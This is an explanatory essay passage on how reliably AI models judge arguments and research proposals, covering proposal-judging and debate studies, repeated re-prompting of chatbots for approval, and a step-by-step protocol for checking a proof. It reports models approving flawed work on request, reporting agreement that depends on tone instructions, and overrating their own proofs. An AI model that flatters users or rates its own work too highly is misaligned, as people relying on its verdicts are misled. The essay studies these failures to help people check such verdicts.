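These results describe models working alone, not in a debate. Cooper and colleagues had one model write a new objection to a position. Another model, after seeing the experts' scores for existing objections to the same position, rated the new one fairly accurately. Experimenters could use this method to test whether critics raise better objections after reading each other's work, or whether a debate moves a judge's ratings closer to the experts' or further away.

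### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are harder to judge than single arguments because their value depends on what would happen if someone carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

In the human part of this study, four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the members of the other pair. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% among revised preferences held with strong confidence. Simple deference to a partner can't explain the rise, because the comparison was with people who had not taken part in the same conversation. However, some of the rise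 must come from selecting confident judgments, and agreement between researchers doesn't prove that they are right. Some disagreements arose simply because a researcher had misread a proposal, a mistake that conversation can easily correct.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Models may focus too much on how closely a proposal fits the question, which helps little when both proposals address the same one.

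Greater general ability doesn't guarantee better judgment here. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although it was among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. There were too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

A panel could make up for such weak judges only if their errors were largely independent. If three models were each right 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would be right 77% of the time when they all agreed, about as often as one researcher. Most of the models scored below 60%, and their errors are probably related. One reader objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. Models might do better with more time to search the literature, or with a critic to point out misreadings.

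### Disagreement on request

When a question has no agreed answer, people may look to the debate itself for signs of how strong a position is. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested how reliable these signs are. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions, each with a fixed list of possible opinions. For each turn, the speaker received an instruction to be friendly and look for common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and test the other's position. It then wrote a reply, reported how far it agreed with its peer, and chose an opinion again.

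Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Their final choices still matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons, so the instructions changed how much disagreement the models reported but rarely changed their opinions.

Qian also measured the probabilities that two open-weight models assigned to their current opinions, which barely changed after a peer's objection. Support for the reasoning changed slightly more. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but its choice of opinion stayed the same.

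This stability contrasts with the peer debates in which models often abandoned correct answers. The questions may explain some of the difference, because a calculation can't refute an opinion. Models that started with the same opinion also had no reason to change it, even when they disagreed mildly in tone. Qian did not test whether debate improved the answers, so the models were not necessarily wrong to keep their opinions.

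A model asked to check a philosophical argument will produce something that reads like an objection if told to attack it, or like approval if told to find common ground. Readers therefore learn little from either response until they examine the reason given.

### Asking until everyone approves

A preprint by Kesana illustrates how hard it is to settle a philosophical question by debate. Four models held twelve debates over three days about whether their own debating system deserved to be called truth-seeking. From these, Kesana derived 24 named failure mechanisms and a general "Epistemic Drift Law". One finding is that rewarding models for converging turns their shared biases into false confidence. This is plausible, and theory and experiments elsewhere support it. But the debates had no ground truth, so they can't show that any confidence was false. Kesana also finds that confidence scores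 are unjustified without ground truth, which would seem to apply to the system's verdict on itself.

People who work alone on a theory can have a similar problem without building any system. Suppose someone outside physics has a new account of gravity and shows it to three chatbots. Two approve and one objects. The author rewrites the paragraph that drew the objection, asks again, perhaps in a warmer tone, and repeats this until all three approve. The result looks like independent confirmation from three companies' models.

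Repeated attempts make unanimous approval much weaker evidence. If each chatbot has a 30% chance of approving a particular flawed theory, and their errors are independent, all three will approve it on a given attempt only 2.7% of the time. After twenty cosmetic rewrites, with fresh answers each time, the chance of at least one unanimous approval is 42%. The author also learns which phrases draw objections, much as a debater in training learns what a judge accepts. Approval after many revisions supports the theory only if the revisions fixed its faults, and the author may be the person least able to tell whether they did.

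Conversation can add a further bias. After a chatbot has spent an hour helping to develop a theory, its context is full of text that treats the theory as sound. Shao and colleagues' generator overrated its own proofs even without that history. Opening a fresh conversation, leaving out the author's name and hopes, and counting every attempt, including the unfavourable ones, takes little effort and removes some of these problems.

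### A protocol for the five-step proof

The following procedure is a way to check whether the five steps prove that the sequence of square roots converges to 2. It combines methods that have some experimental support with others that rest mainly on judgment.

1. **Separate first verdicts.** Three models from different companies read the proof in fresh conversations and answer the question "Which step, if any, fails to follow from the earlier ones, and why?" The user records the answers before any model sees another's. Suppose two models approve the proof and one objects to step 3. There is good evidence for recording votes first, since Batra and colleagues found that discussion left three debaters worth little more than one. The choice of three models is a matter of judgment.

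2. **One independent critique.** A model that has not seen those verdicts looks for faults, and may report that there are none. Another model then checks each alleged fault. Here the checker could dismiss a false alarm, such as the complaint about squaring in step 4. Elasky and colleagues' experiments suggest that one critique is about as useful as a full debate, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* supports checking the criticism. Neither result comes from philosophical arguments.

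3. **A prompt for the opposite conclusion.** The user tells a fresh model that the proof is invalid and asks for a case in which the same steps lead to a false result. A successful answer is the sequence 3, 7, 47, …, whose terms grow without limit. Using such a prompt is mostly a judgment, because a model will usually produce some objection when ordered to. Qian's results are a reason to ignore the stated disagreement and keep only what someone can check.

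4. **Numerical and formal checks.** A calculator confirms the terms of the counterexample. It also shows the original sequence approaching 2, which supports the conclusion but not the proof. In Lean, step 3 fails for lack of a proof of convergence. These checks rest on arithmetic and logic and do not depend on any model's reliability. Deciding that the Lean statement matches the original claim takes human judgment.

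5. **A human ruling on the disputed step.** The person doesn't have to assess the whole proof, only whether steps 1 and 2 show that the terms approach a limit. They say how the terms are formed and that every term is positive, so they do not. It seems sensible to hide the vote count until the person has decided, though no experiment described here has tested this on proofs.

The ruling is that the proof fails, although its conclusion is true. The proof can be repaired in two lines. If a term x lies between 0 and 2, the next term, √(2 + x), is less than 2, and it is greater than x because x² < x + 2. The terms therefore keep rising but never pass 2, so they have a limit, and the rest of the proof works. The user should put the repaired proof through the same checks and keep the record of the failed one, so that a later approval isn't mistaken for approval of a first attempt.

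If no model objects to anything, the procedure needs a different ending. A person can read all of a five-step proof. In a longer one, they should check some steps at random, which works even when every model has the same blind spot, and some lines that introduce a new object or cite an outside theorem, where a missing condition is easy to overlook. The advice to check those lines is a judgment. If the user has tested the panel on arguments with planted flaws, the resulting ratio indicates how much weight to give the unanimous approval.

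Little of the fourth step applies to a philosophical argument. The user can still ask separate copies of a model how likely each premise is, and how likely all of them are to be true together, and look for contradictions. A counterexample may be an imagined case about which people have different intuitions. The human may then rule that the conclusion follows if a certain premise is true, but that experts who fully understand the premise disagree about whether it is.
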